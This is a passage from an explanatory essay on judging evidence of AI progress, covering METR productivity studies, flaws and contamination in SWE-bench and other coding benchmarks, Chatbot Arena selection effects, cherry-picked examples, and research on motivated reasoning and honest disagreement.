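Even so, METR (2026) thinks that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured. Its main reason is selection effects, or distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. By late 2025, more programmers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that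 would take twenty hours by hand but two with AI.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A programmer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, five of them take 90 minutes each and the other five take 30, so AI cuts the total time by 40%. The programmer holds back four of the 30-minute tasks and submits the other six to the trial. AI cuts the time on those six by only 20%, so the trial misses half the real gain.

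The trial had other problems that METR considers less serious. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If programmers mainly gave up on the slowest tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was. Programmers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while an agent was running.

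METR's argument assumes that programmers can tell which tasks AI will speed up, but the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about its effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), examines this assumption using the second trial's data. The estimated speedup was 12% on tasks where programmers expected AI to save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. AI helped more where programmers expected it to, but the difference was modest.

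TFD then roughly estimated what the trial had missed. It assumed that half of the tasks and programmers were absent, and that the absent ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the overall speedup from 6% to about 20%. TFD chose its assumptions to favour a large gain and gave no margin of error. But the estimate could still be too low, because the method cannot account for tasks unlike any that programmers submitted, such as a twenty-hour job that AI does in two hours.

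People who think AI has become much more useful to programmers can cite the change between the two trials as weak support, but sceptics can fairly answer that the second trial did not establish any speedup. The −18% figure does not measure how much the tools had improved.

### What newer measurements add

In spring 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, and published the results in May. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

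AI can increase people's speed more than the value of their work because they use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard far faster than by hand, but the dashboard adds little value if the project hardly needed one. A user who says AI has tripled their speed and a manager who sees only a modest increase in useful results may therefore both be right.

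The respondents also thought the tools had improved. On one of the value questions, their median estimate was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. The 2025 figure relies on memory, so it may partly reflect what people now think of the old tools.

METR found reasons to suspect that people had exaggerated their gains. Its own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group it examined. It also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. In a third case, it thought that agents were doing an impressive amount of work, but suspected that they had increased the quantity of work more than its value.

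Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and AI enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. In the second trial, enthusiasts were more likely to decline to take part. The survey may therefore overstate the gain from AI while the trial understates it, so the large gap between their results does not show that respondents were wrong by that much.

Researchers can also estimate the gain from records of people's work. A METR researcher collected 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues in January 2026. The researcher used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI, then compared this with the time each colleague had spent. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times the time spent.

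The researcher treats these figures as a rough upper limit. The language model usually estimated longer times than people did, and colleagues gave Claude Code the work they expected it to do well. Colleagues also spent part of the day on other things, which lowers the overall speedup. Someone who programs for four hours at four times the normal speed and spends four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, or 2.5 times the normal amount.

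When the researcher asked several colleagues how much time Claude Code had saved them, they all gave lower figures than the language model had estimated. The colleague with the largest saving ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's earlier trials assigned tasks one at a time, so they could have missed gains from running several agents at once.

In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published on 30 November 2026), everyone worked with AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active working time to make the same script for fine-tuning a model run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, making them 1.8 times as fast.

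This pilot comes closer than the earlier trials to testing whether a new model is better when people use it. Nobody had to remember the old model or guess how long the work would have taken without AI, and the script's running time gave an objective result. It is good evidence for the view that recent models have improved a lot at technical work. But the pilot had only one task, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its main research. Karpathy's account would also predict a large gain on a task this easy to check, so the result is weak evidence about whether Fable 5 writes better letters.

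Doubts about felt speed are also relevant to METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR surveyed employees and interviewed about 15 staff. But METR also examined the performance of released and unreleased models, so the estimate does not depend on employees' impressions alone. The more important reservations are that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies.

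### Where users notice what companies miss

Users can misjudge how fast they work or raise their standards and still be right that something has broken. When Claude Code's users complained that it was forgetting things, there was a bug that Anthropic's tests had missed. The users had noticed a specific change in what the tool did, which is easier to judge than whether it has become less intelligent overall.

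Companies that look for such problems in their customers' feedback may see very few of them. Hong and colleagues sampled 40,000 conversations with the Chinese AI assistant they studied and found only 65 clicks on the dislike button, but 10,337 cases in which users repeated their request and 4,773 in which they rephrased it. People have other reasons to repeat themselves, but a company that watches only the dislike button will miss most of its unhappy customers.

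Tests that use AI models as judges can miss the same problems. Hong and colleagues showed 26 models a set of answers, half of which users had liked and half disliked, and asked the models to predict the users' reactions. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, identified 89.1% of the liked answers but only 61.5% of the disliked ones. DeepSeek V3 identified just 11.6% of the disliked answers. All 26 models were too favourable, so a company that relied on one of them to check a new release could approve answers that annoy its customers. The most common fault in the disliked answers was that they were too long.

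A newer model can also be worse at ordinary conversation. Hong and colleagues' AI judge approved 37.1% of GPT-5.1's answers but 30.8% of GPT-5.2's. Rising expectations cannot explain the difference, because the judge applied the same standard to both models. A user who found GPT-5.2 less helpful in everyday chat may therefore have been right, even if it was better at other work. However, the test is narrow and the judge can make mistakes.

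Hong and colleagues suggest that users' expectations may rise as models become more capable, and ask whether users' experience can keep up. If it cannot, companies could keep releasing better models without customers becoming more satisfied. The customers' reports of their satisfaction would be accurate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from them that the models had stopped improving.

A user's report deserves the most weight when it describes a specific, recent change that other people can look for, such as a file type that the product no longer opens. It deserves less when it compares overall quality with a memory from last year, or estimates the time saved on work that nobody did by hand. Users who have kept old answers can send the same requests again, remove the dates, mix the old and new answers, and ask a colleague to choose the better answer in each pair. If the colleague usually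 prefers the old answers, the complaint is worth investigating. Otherwise, the user's standards have probably risen.

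## Evidence that others cannot check, and examples chosen to persuade

A colleague's blind comparison of old and new answers can settle an argument within one office, but people outside have to trust that the office chose fair requests and reported the outcome honestly. Public arguments about AI progress often have the same problem. Outsiders must take results on trust when testers keep their questions secret, but publishing the questions risks letting them into models' training data.

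### How a public test wore out

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies routinely quoted scores on it when they launched models. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and has broken nothing else.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were limiting progress. It had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

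The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Often the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for repairs that were never mentioned in their bug reports.

OpenAI examined only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of all 500. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, so the leading models were already near the highest score they could fairly earn. The test's flaws therefore explain part of the slow rise in scores, which could be mistaken for a slowdown in AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%. It now labels the benchmark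 "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized some of the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the bug report did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed prior knowledge of roughly when the project had added it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem in some cases.

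Faulty tests make scores too low and contamination makes them too high, but these errors don't cancel out. A model trained on the original fix can meet requirements that the problem doesn't state, so it can pass a faulty test that a more capable model fails. OpenAI did not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recall, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of any score came from memorization.

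OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The older models faced the same broken tasks, so the flaws alone do not explain the rise. But some tests rejected correct fixes and others accepted incomplete ones, so it is hard to say what a score of 80.3% means.

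OpenAI's reviewers could find these faults because they could read the tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of such audits, the hidden requirements in its tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

### Grading code as a project's maintainers would

Code can pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests.

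Maintainers are inconsistent too. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written fixes that their projects had adopted years before. After METR adjusted for this, the models' automatic scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from maintainers.

The automatic scores also seemed to rise 9.6 points a year faster, which would support the view that scores overstate gains in usefulness. METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and no model could revise its work after feedback, which human contributors normally do.

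Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around what project maintainers would accept. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution earns points for each weighted criterion it meets, but gets zero if it fails any criterion that a maintainer would require before accepting it.

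Many of these criteria cover things a good programmer would do without being told. If a bug report describes a fault in one part of the program and a similar part has the same fault, the model should fix both. It should also reuse existing code, follow the project's conventions and write tests that catch real bugs.

These are some of the scores at launch in October, next to the same models' scores on the previous version:

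| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 leads Kimi K3 by about 10 points on the old version of the benchmark and 28 on the new one, so two people who read different versions could disagree about how far apart the models are. The scores are not success rates, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% does not mean that a maintainer would accept 45.5% of its solutions.

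The table includes Cognition's own model, SWE-2, which launched in September. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) prominently reported its 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Among the eight models for which Cognition published both scores, SWE-2 then fell from third place to sixth on the new tasks. Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2's lead over Kimi K3 stayed at about six points. So although the fall in rank might suggest that Cognition had tuned SWE-2 to the old tasks, the benefit of the extra training seems to have carried over to the new ones.

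Outside checks on *FrontierCode 1.1* are still limited. In October, Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI would start reviewing the quality of benchmarks. Epoch AI's entry for *FrontierCode 1.1* is labeled "Not enough info".

### Tests that only their owners can see

Many people keep a set of prompts to try on each new model. Such a set can match its owner's work better than any public benchmark. Models are also less likely to have learned the answers if they have never been online, though the risk rises if the owner uses a service that trains on customers' conversations. The results may be all the owner needs to choose a product, but they are weaker evidence for anyone else, who cannot tell whether the set has 20 prompts or 200, or whether the owner dropped those that gave inconvenient results.

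The owner of a private test can partly solve this by publishing a hash of the prompts before a new model comes out. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one letter of the file almost always changes the code. When the owner later reveals the prompts, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that they haven't changed. But once the prompts are public, they can leak into training data like those of any other public test.

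AI companies also have internal tests, which they often describe only briefly. In its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), OpenAI reported results on its Production Benchmarks, safety tests that measure how often a model avoids giving answers that OpenAI's rules prohibit. The company described the tests as difficult conversations representative of challenging examples from real use, but did not state how many there were or include any of them. Its documentation for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 still used nearly the same description.

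OpenAI did explain that it built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. This way of choosing cases can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of sensitive conversations, but their mistakes are unrelated. If a company collects 1,000 conversations that the old model mishandled and gives them to the new one, the new one will mishandle only about 100 and seem far safer, although both models are equally safe overall.

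Results can be unflattering despite the bias. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. On emotional reliance (encouraging an unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT), it also did slightly worse in the Production Benchmarks, but early measurements of real conversations showed an improvement. People who each saw a different one of these two results could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model had become safer, and outsiders cannot examine either set of conversations.

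An independent organisation with a secret test has less reason to favour one company, and it can run every model in the same way. But if the test is faulty, outsiders may never find out. A secret benchmark with as many broken tasks as SWE-Bench Pro would still produce precise-looking scores. The test is also not fully secret if the organisation uses a company's API, because the company's computers receive the questions. The organisation has to trust the company not to keep the questions for training.

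Even scores on public tests are hard to check if a company does not explain how it produced them. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) looked at scores from a week in September when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Taken at face value, the scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie doubted that ranking because the companies had published very little about their harnesses, prompts and methods.

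When both the test and the model are public, outsiders can at least repeat the run. Reiter (2025), a blogger on language technology, reports that Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter concluded that OpenAI had adjusted the set-up in a way that was perhaps defensible but made comparisons with other models meaningless. In February 2026 the makers of SWE-bench ran the current models themselves, using the same harness for each. Willison (2026) welcomed the results in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* because they did not come from the AI companies.

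Outsiders cannot repeat a run on an unreleased model, but they can sometimes check what it produced, as with PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. If a company announces that an unreleased model has doubled its researchers' output, outsiders have nothing similar to check and must rely on the company or on an organisation it allows inside, as Anthropic did with METR.

### The best of 27 attempts

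Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers, seems to avoid the choice between leaked questions and secret ones. Visitors write new questions every day, so there is no fixed set of answers to memorise, and anyone can take part. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a company could enter several versions of a model under false names before a launch, see how each one scored, and make only the best one public.

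"The Leaderboard Illusion" uses comparisons collected from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. It reports 27 private model versions from Meta in the month before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten private versions, and academic laboratories had none.

This helps a company even if all the versions are equally good. Each score comes from a limited number of votes, so chance pushes some above the model's true level and others below it. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Singh and colleagues state the general rule like this:

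E[ max( *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ ) ] > E[ *b*ₖ ]

Here *b*ₖ is the measured score of any one version, *n* is the number of versions, and E is the average over many repetitions. The best of several noisy scores is therefore higher on average than a single score.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of this on the site, in which two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the AI company Cohere, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. LMArena is right, since identical copies would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit this noise by publishing only its best score.

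The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. The copies' margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points if they are the usual 95% margins. LMArena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes add only about 11 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The table shows the average gain from noise alone under each assumption:

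| Versions tested | Gain in standard deviations | Points if one is 11 | Points if one is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues suggest larger gains, but their figures conflict. They report in one passage that a simulation gave about 100 extra points for 10 versions, and in another about 50 for 20 versions. LMArena objects that the result depends on a spread between versions that the researchers chose arbitrarily.

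A gain of 22 points can move a model several places up the leaderboard. But on the site's scale it means winning only about 53% of comparisons against an equally good model, and few users would notice that difference. The progress that Chen and colleagues found between May 2023 and August 2024 corresponds to roughly 220 points. Picking the best of many noisy scores can therefore change which company seems to be ahead, but it cannot explain most of the progress that voters saw.

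LMArena also points out that the gain fades as new people vote. If a model keeps its old votes and receives an equal number of new ones, about half the gain disappears, and with many more votes almost all of it does. But by then the company may already have advertised its launch-day rank.

Companies usually test versions that differ, so they also gain by finding the better one. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Aya model, one scored 1097 and the other 1059. LMArena regards this as a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That reply is fair if customers get the same version and want what the site's voters want. Singh and colleagues warn that the version on the leaderboard may not be the one on sale.

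Companies with many models on the site also receive more of its visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from none to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live site. The experiment does show that a model can learn a test's typical questions without seeing the exact ones.

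LMArena rejects the charge of favouritism. It published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and it says any developer may enter as many versions as LMArena's systems can handle. It also says that Cohere, where many of the critics work, had itself tested nine unreleased models in 2025.

After the criticism, LMArena announced plans to state this openness explicitly, mark retired models, and label some new scores "provisional". If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its model's score would keep that label until the model received 2,000 new votes after release. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label but could still get about three-quarters of the gain from testing 27. The plans did not include the critics' main demand that the site permanently publish every score, including those of unreleased versions. The critics also proposed a limit on private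 testing, such as three versions at a time.

### What one example can prove

People who post examples of AI at its best or worst also choose from many attempts. Suppose people use a model a million times a day and it makes an obvious mistake 1% of the time. Its critics then have 10,000 mistakes a day they could post. If the next release cuts the rate to 0.1%, they will still have 1,000. If the better model attracts ten times as much use, the number returns to 10,000, even though each request is ten times less likely to fail.

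Rare successes can also supply many examples. If a model used a million times a day does something astonishing once in every 100,000 uses, its fans will have ten new examples a day. A company preparing a demonstration can make many attempts and show only the best. If one attempt in twenty looks impressive, 100 attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one impressive result. Viewers learn much more from the demonstration if the company reveals how many attempts it made.

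A single genuine example can disprove a claim that no model can do a certain task, or that a model never makes a certain mistake. One such mistake may be enough to stop a hospital from letting the model work unsupervised. But one example gives almost no information about how often a model succeeds or fails. With a million uses a day, someone will almost certainly find a failure whether the failure rate is 1% or 0.1%, so a screenshot of one does not help show which rate is correct.

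Even showing that a model can do a task requires ruling out other explanations for its success, such as help from a person or an answer in the training data. GPT-5.2 reproduced a SWE-bench fix from memory, which does not show that it could have worked the fix out. Because OpenAI's transcripts of such cases are also chosen examples, they prove that some of the benchmark leaked into training but not how much.

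A checked proof of an open conjecture, like those of autumn 2026, is the clearest case in which one example is enough. No complete proof existed for the model to memorise, and the theorem remains proved however many attempts failed first. To find out how often AI can solve open problems, though, researchers would need to choose the problems in advance and count the failures too.

When someone posts an example of a model failing, others can learn more by sending the same request 20 times, each in a new conversation. If the model fails 15 times, it clearly handles that request badly, but the test doesn't show how often users make similar requests. To estimate the overall failure rate, a tester needs a random sample of real use, because hand-picked screenshots don't show how common failures are, however many people collect. If 10 out of 1,000 randomly chosen requests fail, the true rate is probably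 between about 0.5% and 1.8%.

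## Interests, prior beliefs and trust in sources

People who cannot check a result have to decide whether to believe whoever reported it, and at that point arguments about AI progress often turn personal. Sceptics accuse companies of exaggerating to raise money, and enthusiasts accuse critics of being unable to admit a mistake. Often the charge is motivated reasoning, the tendency to accept arguments that fit one's beliefs at face value and scrutinise those that don't (Edwards, 1996). This differs from lying because someone can do it while sincerely trying to be fair.

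### Experiments on unwelcome evidence

*Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the classic experiment. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong views, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students also read criticisms of each study's methods and rated the studies on a scale from −8 to 8.

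Supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the study that found a deterrent effect at 1.5 and that of the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same material, supporters reported moving 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents 1.7 points further against it. When the students had seen only a study's result, both groups reported moving in the direction of that result. After they had also read about the methods, each group reported moving towards its own side, whichever study it was judging.

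Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment online with 118 people and got very similar ratings. But they object that the original had no control condition. Everyone read both studies, so the experiment could not show what either study did to people's views. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies people read on each side, supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study that found none lowered it by about the same amount. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had already concluded that mixed evidence seldom makes people more extreme.

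People rate evidence they dislike as weaker, though it may still change their minds. This is the part of the research that has held up. Rating such evidence lower can be reasonable. Someone whose bathroom scales show a loss of 20 kilos overnight should suspect the scales. Similarly, a programmer who has watched AI agents finish real work for a year has reason to look for mistakes in a study that finds agents can't do such work.

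In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults and found that those who were better with numbers showed more of this bias. Each person saw a small table of results from an invented study, either a trial of a skin cream or a comparison of cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were always the same, but the researchers swapped the column headings for some people, which reversed the correct conclusion.

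Reading the table correctly means comparing rates of improvement. Suppose 200 people who used the cream got better and 100 got worse, while 90 non-users got better and 30 got worse. Only 67% of users improved, compared with 75% of non-users. The cream still seems to work, because more users got better than worse, and more users than non-users got better.

Overall, 59% of people gave the wrong answer. On the handgun table, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. That gap was 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 among highly numerate ones. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people mostly used their skill when the answer that seemed obvious was unwelcome.

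If so, technical experts might be especially biased when they argue about benchmarks. But other researchers have mostly failed to replicate the finding about numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team that replicated it, six that failed to and three with mixed results. Kahan had suggested that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested a representative sample of 2,355 Americans on five political topics, using the original numbers.

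People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numeracy improved their accuracy equally whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control alone, the gap was about 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. The original study found the opposite, a larger gap among more numerate people, but the difference between the two groups here could be due to chance.

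Results on COVID-19 also conflict. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant differences between Democrats and Republicans. But PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus related polarization is stronger* describes surveys of 1,267 Americans in 2020, in which people with higher cognitive ability were more politically divided. Surveys like these cannot separate bias from other causes of division, such as reading different news.

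### How honest people can end up disagreeing

Two people can also disagree when neither is biased. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem that sets out when this should be impossible. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- **Common priors:** the two people start with the same probabilities, so they would believe the same things if they had the same information.
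- **Common knowledge of their conclusions:** each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

If two people start with the same prior beliefs, and their updated beliefs about a question are common knowledge between them, those updated beliefs must be equal. Cowen and Hanson (2004) illustrate this in *Are Disagreements Honest?* with two witnesses to a speeding car. John thinks it was an old Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer Chevrolet. If Mary considers John honest and no worse a witness than she is, his opinion is evidence about the car, and she has no reason to give her own first impression more weight just because it is hers. If they keep exchanging opinions, they should end up agreeing, even without explaining what they saw.

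Now suppose that Ruth and Sam each think there is a 50% chance that a new model is much better than the last one. They agree that if it is, its maker will announce a leap 95% of the time. But Ruth thinks the maker would announce one only 20% of the time if the model were not much better, and Sam puts this at 90%. The maker announces a leap. Each of them can then calculate:

probability that the model is much better = *p* × *a* / ( *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* )

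Here *p* is the prior, *a* is the chance of an announcement if the model is much better, and *b* is the chance of one if it isn't. This gives 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.10), or about 83%, for Ruth and 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.45), or about 51%, for Sam. Both reasoned correctly from the same announcement, and they now differ by more than 30 percentage points.

Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to Ruth and Sam because they lack common priors. They had the same prior about the model, but the theorem requires the same priors about everything relevant, including how often the maker exaggerates. They can therefore share their conclusions and argue at length without either having to change their mind. In most online arguments the other assumption fails too, because people rarely state a probability and often doubt that their opponents mean what they say.

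Ruth and Sam may have formed their views of the maker from experience. If Sam remembers three disappointing launches, those are evidence, and Ruth should trust the maker less once she hears about them. Only the disagreement that remains after they share everything they know comes from different priors.

Trusting a company is also different from being optimistic about its models. If the maker had announced nothing, Ruth's probability would have fallen to about 6% and Sam's to 33%, making Ruth the more pessimistic.

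A source that Ruth and Sam both trust brings their estimates closer together. Suppose that after the announcement an independent tester also reports a large gain, and both think the tester would report one 90% of the time if the gain were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Ruth's confidence that the gain is real rises to about 98% and Sam's to about 90%. The gap between them shrinks from 31 points to 7, although they still disagree about how much to trust the maker.

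Cowen and Hanson are less charitable about most real disagreements. They suspect that people dismiss others' opinions because they assume they reason better, but object when others assume the same. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. They call such disagreements dishonest, by which they mean self-deception more than lying.

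Their theory also gives a rough warning sign. In an honest exchange between people with common priors, neither should be able to predict whether the other's next opinion will be higher or lower than their own. If two commentators have read each other for years and one still knows before every launch that the other will be less impressed, either their priors differ or at least one of them isn't learning from the other. Sam's distrust of a company doesn't fit Cowen and Hanson's description, because it isn't a belief about Sam's own abilities. It would fit if Sam's only reason were "I see through hype better than Ruth does".

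Prior beliefs can also change the evidence people get. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with AI. A worker who overestimates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range a better AI can then make overall results worse. A worker who underestimates it puts too much effort into each project and gains more slowly than they could. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that an enthusiast who stops checking the AI's work may be disappointed by an upgrade, while a sceptic who redoes most of that work may hardly notice one.

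### Who gains from which answer

Almost everyone who argues about AI progress has something at stake. These are some of the reasons people in each position could have for wanting one answer or the other:

| Group | A reason to see large gains | A reason to see small gains |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and investors | Sales and share prices rise | Regulators worry less |
| Critics with a public record | A dramatic change of mind attracts readers | Their past predictions look right |
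| Workers | Skill with AI tools becomes more valuable | Their older skills keep their value |
| Safety advocates | Their warnings get attention and funding | The danger they fear is further away |
| Officials who want regulation | New rules look urgent | Company claims look like hype that needs policing |
| Officials who oppose regulation | Rules could cost the country its lead | Rules look unnecessary |

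Every group has motives on both sides, so an opponent can find one for almost any opinion. It is more useful to check whether people's errors lean the way their interests would predict. In October 2026 Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, as their interests would suggest, but only slightly. Todd estimates that readers should have expected anything these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

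Superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Neither superforecasters nor the public has as obvious a stake as a chief executive, so interests cannot be the main reason for the errors. Todd writes a newsletter about artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work), a subject that matters more if progress is fast.

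Another scorekeeper gives a much worse picture of the companies. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The misses included forecasts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. The site grades each settled forecast as a hit or a miss, so one that comes true six months late counts the same as one that never does. Loud predictions are also likely to be extreme. Both scorekeepers can therefore be accurate and still leave readers with opposite impressions of company leaders.

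The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is more one-sided. It goes back to a 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It sorts its entries into "falsified" and "open", with no category for predictions that came true, so it cannot show how often forecasters are right.

Surveys of workers are also hard to interpret. Qi and Wang cite one in which 62% of employees called AI significantly overhyped and 86% said they were not using AI tools to their full potential. These employees may be protecting their skills, but they may also have tried poor tools, or they may do work at which AI has improved little. The survey came from GoTo, a software company with its own interest in how employees use technology.

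### People who went against their record

A change of mind is stronger evidence of honest judgment when the person has something to lose by it. Patel's change of mind, described earlier, is one of several from 2026. In January Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks of about 24 hours. Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the prediction much too conservative. METR's estimate of this task length had risen from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. At the long-run pace, that rise would have taken roughly eight months. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

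Todd also admits having been too cautious in 2025. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. These forecasters all contradicted their earlier views, but they did not clearly act against their interests, because faster progress makes their work more important.

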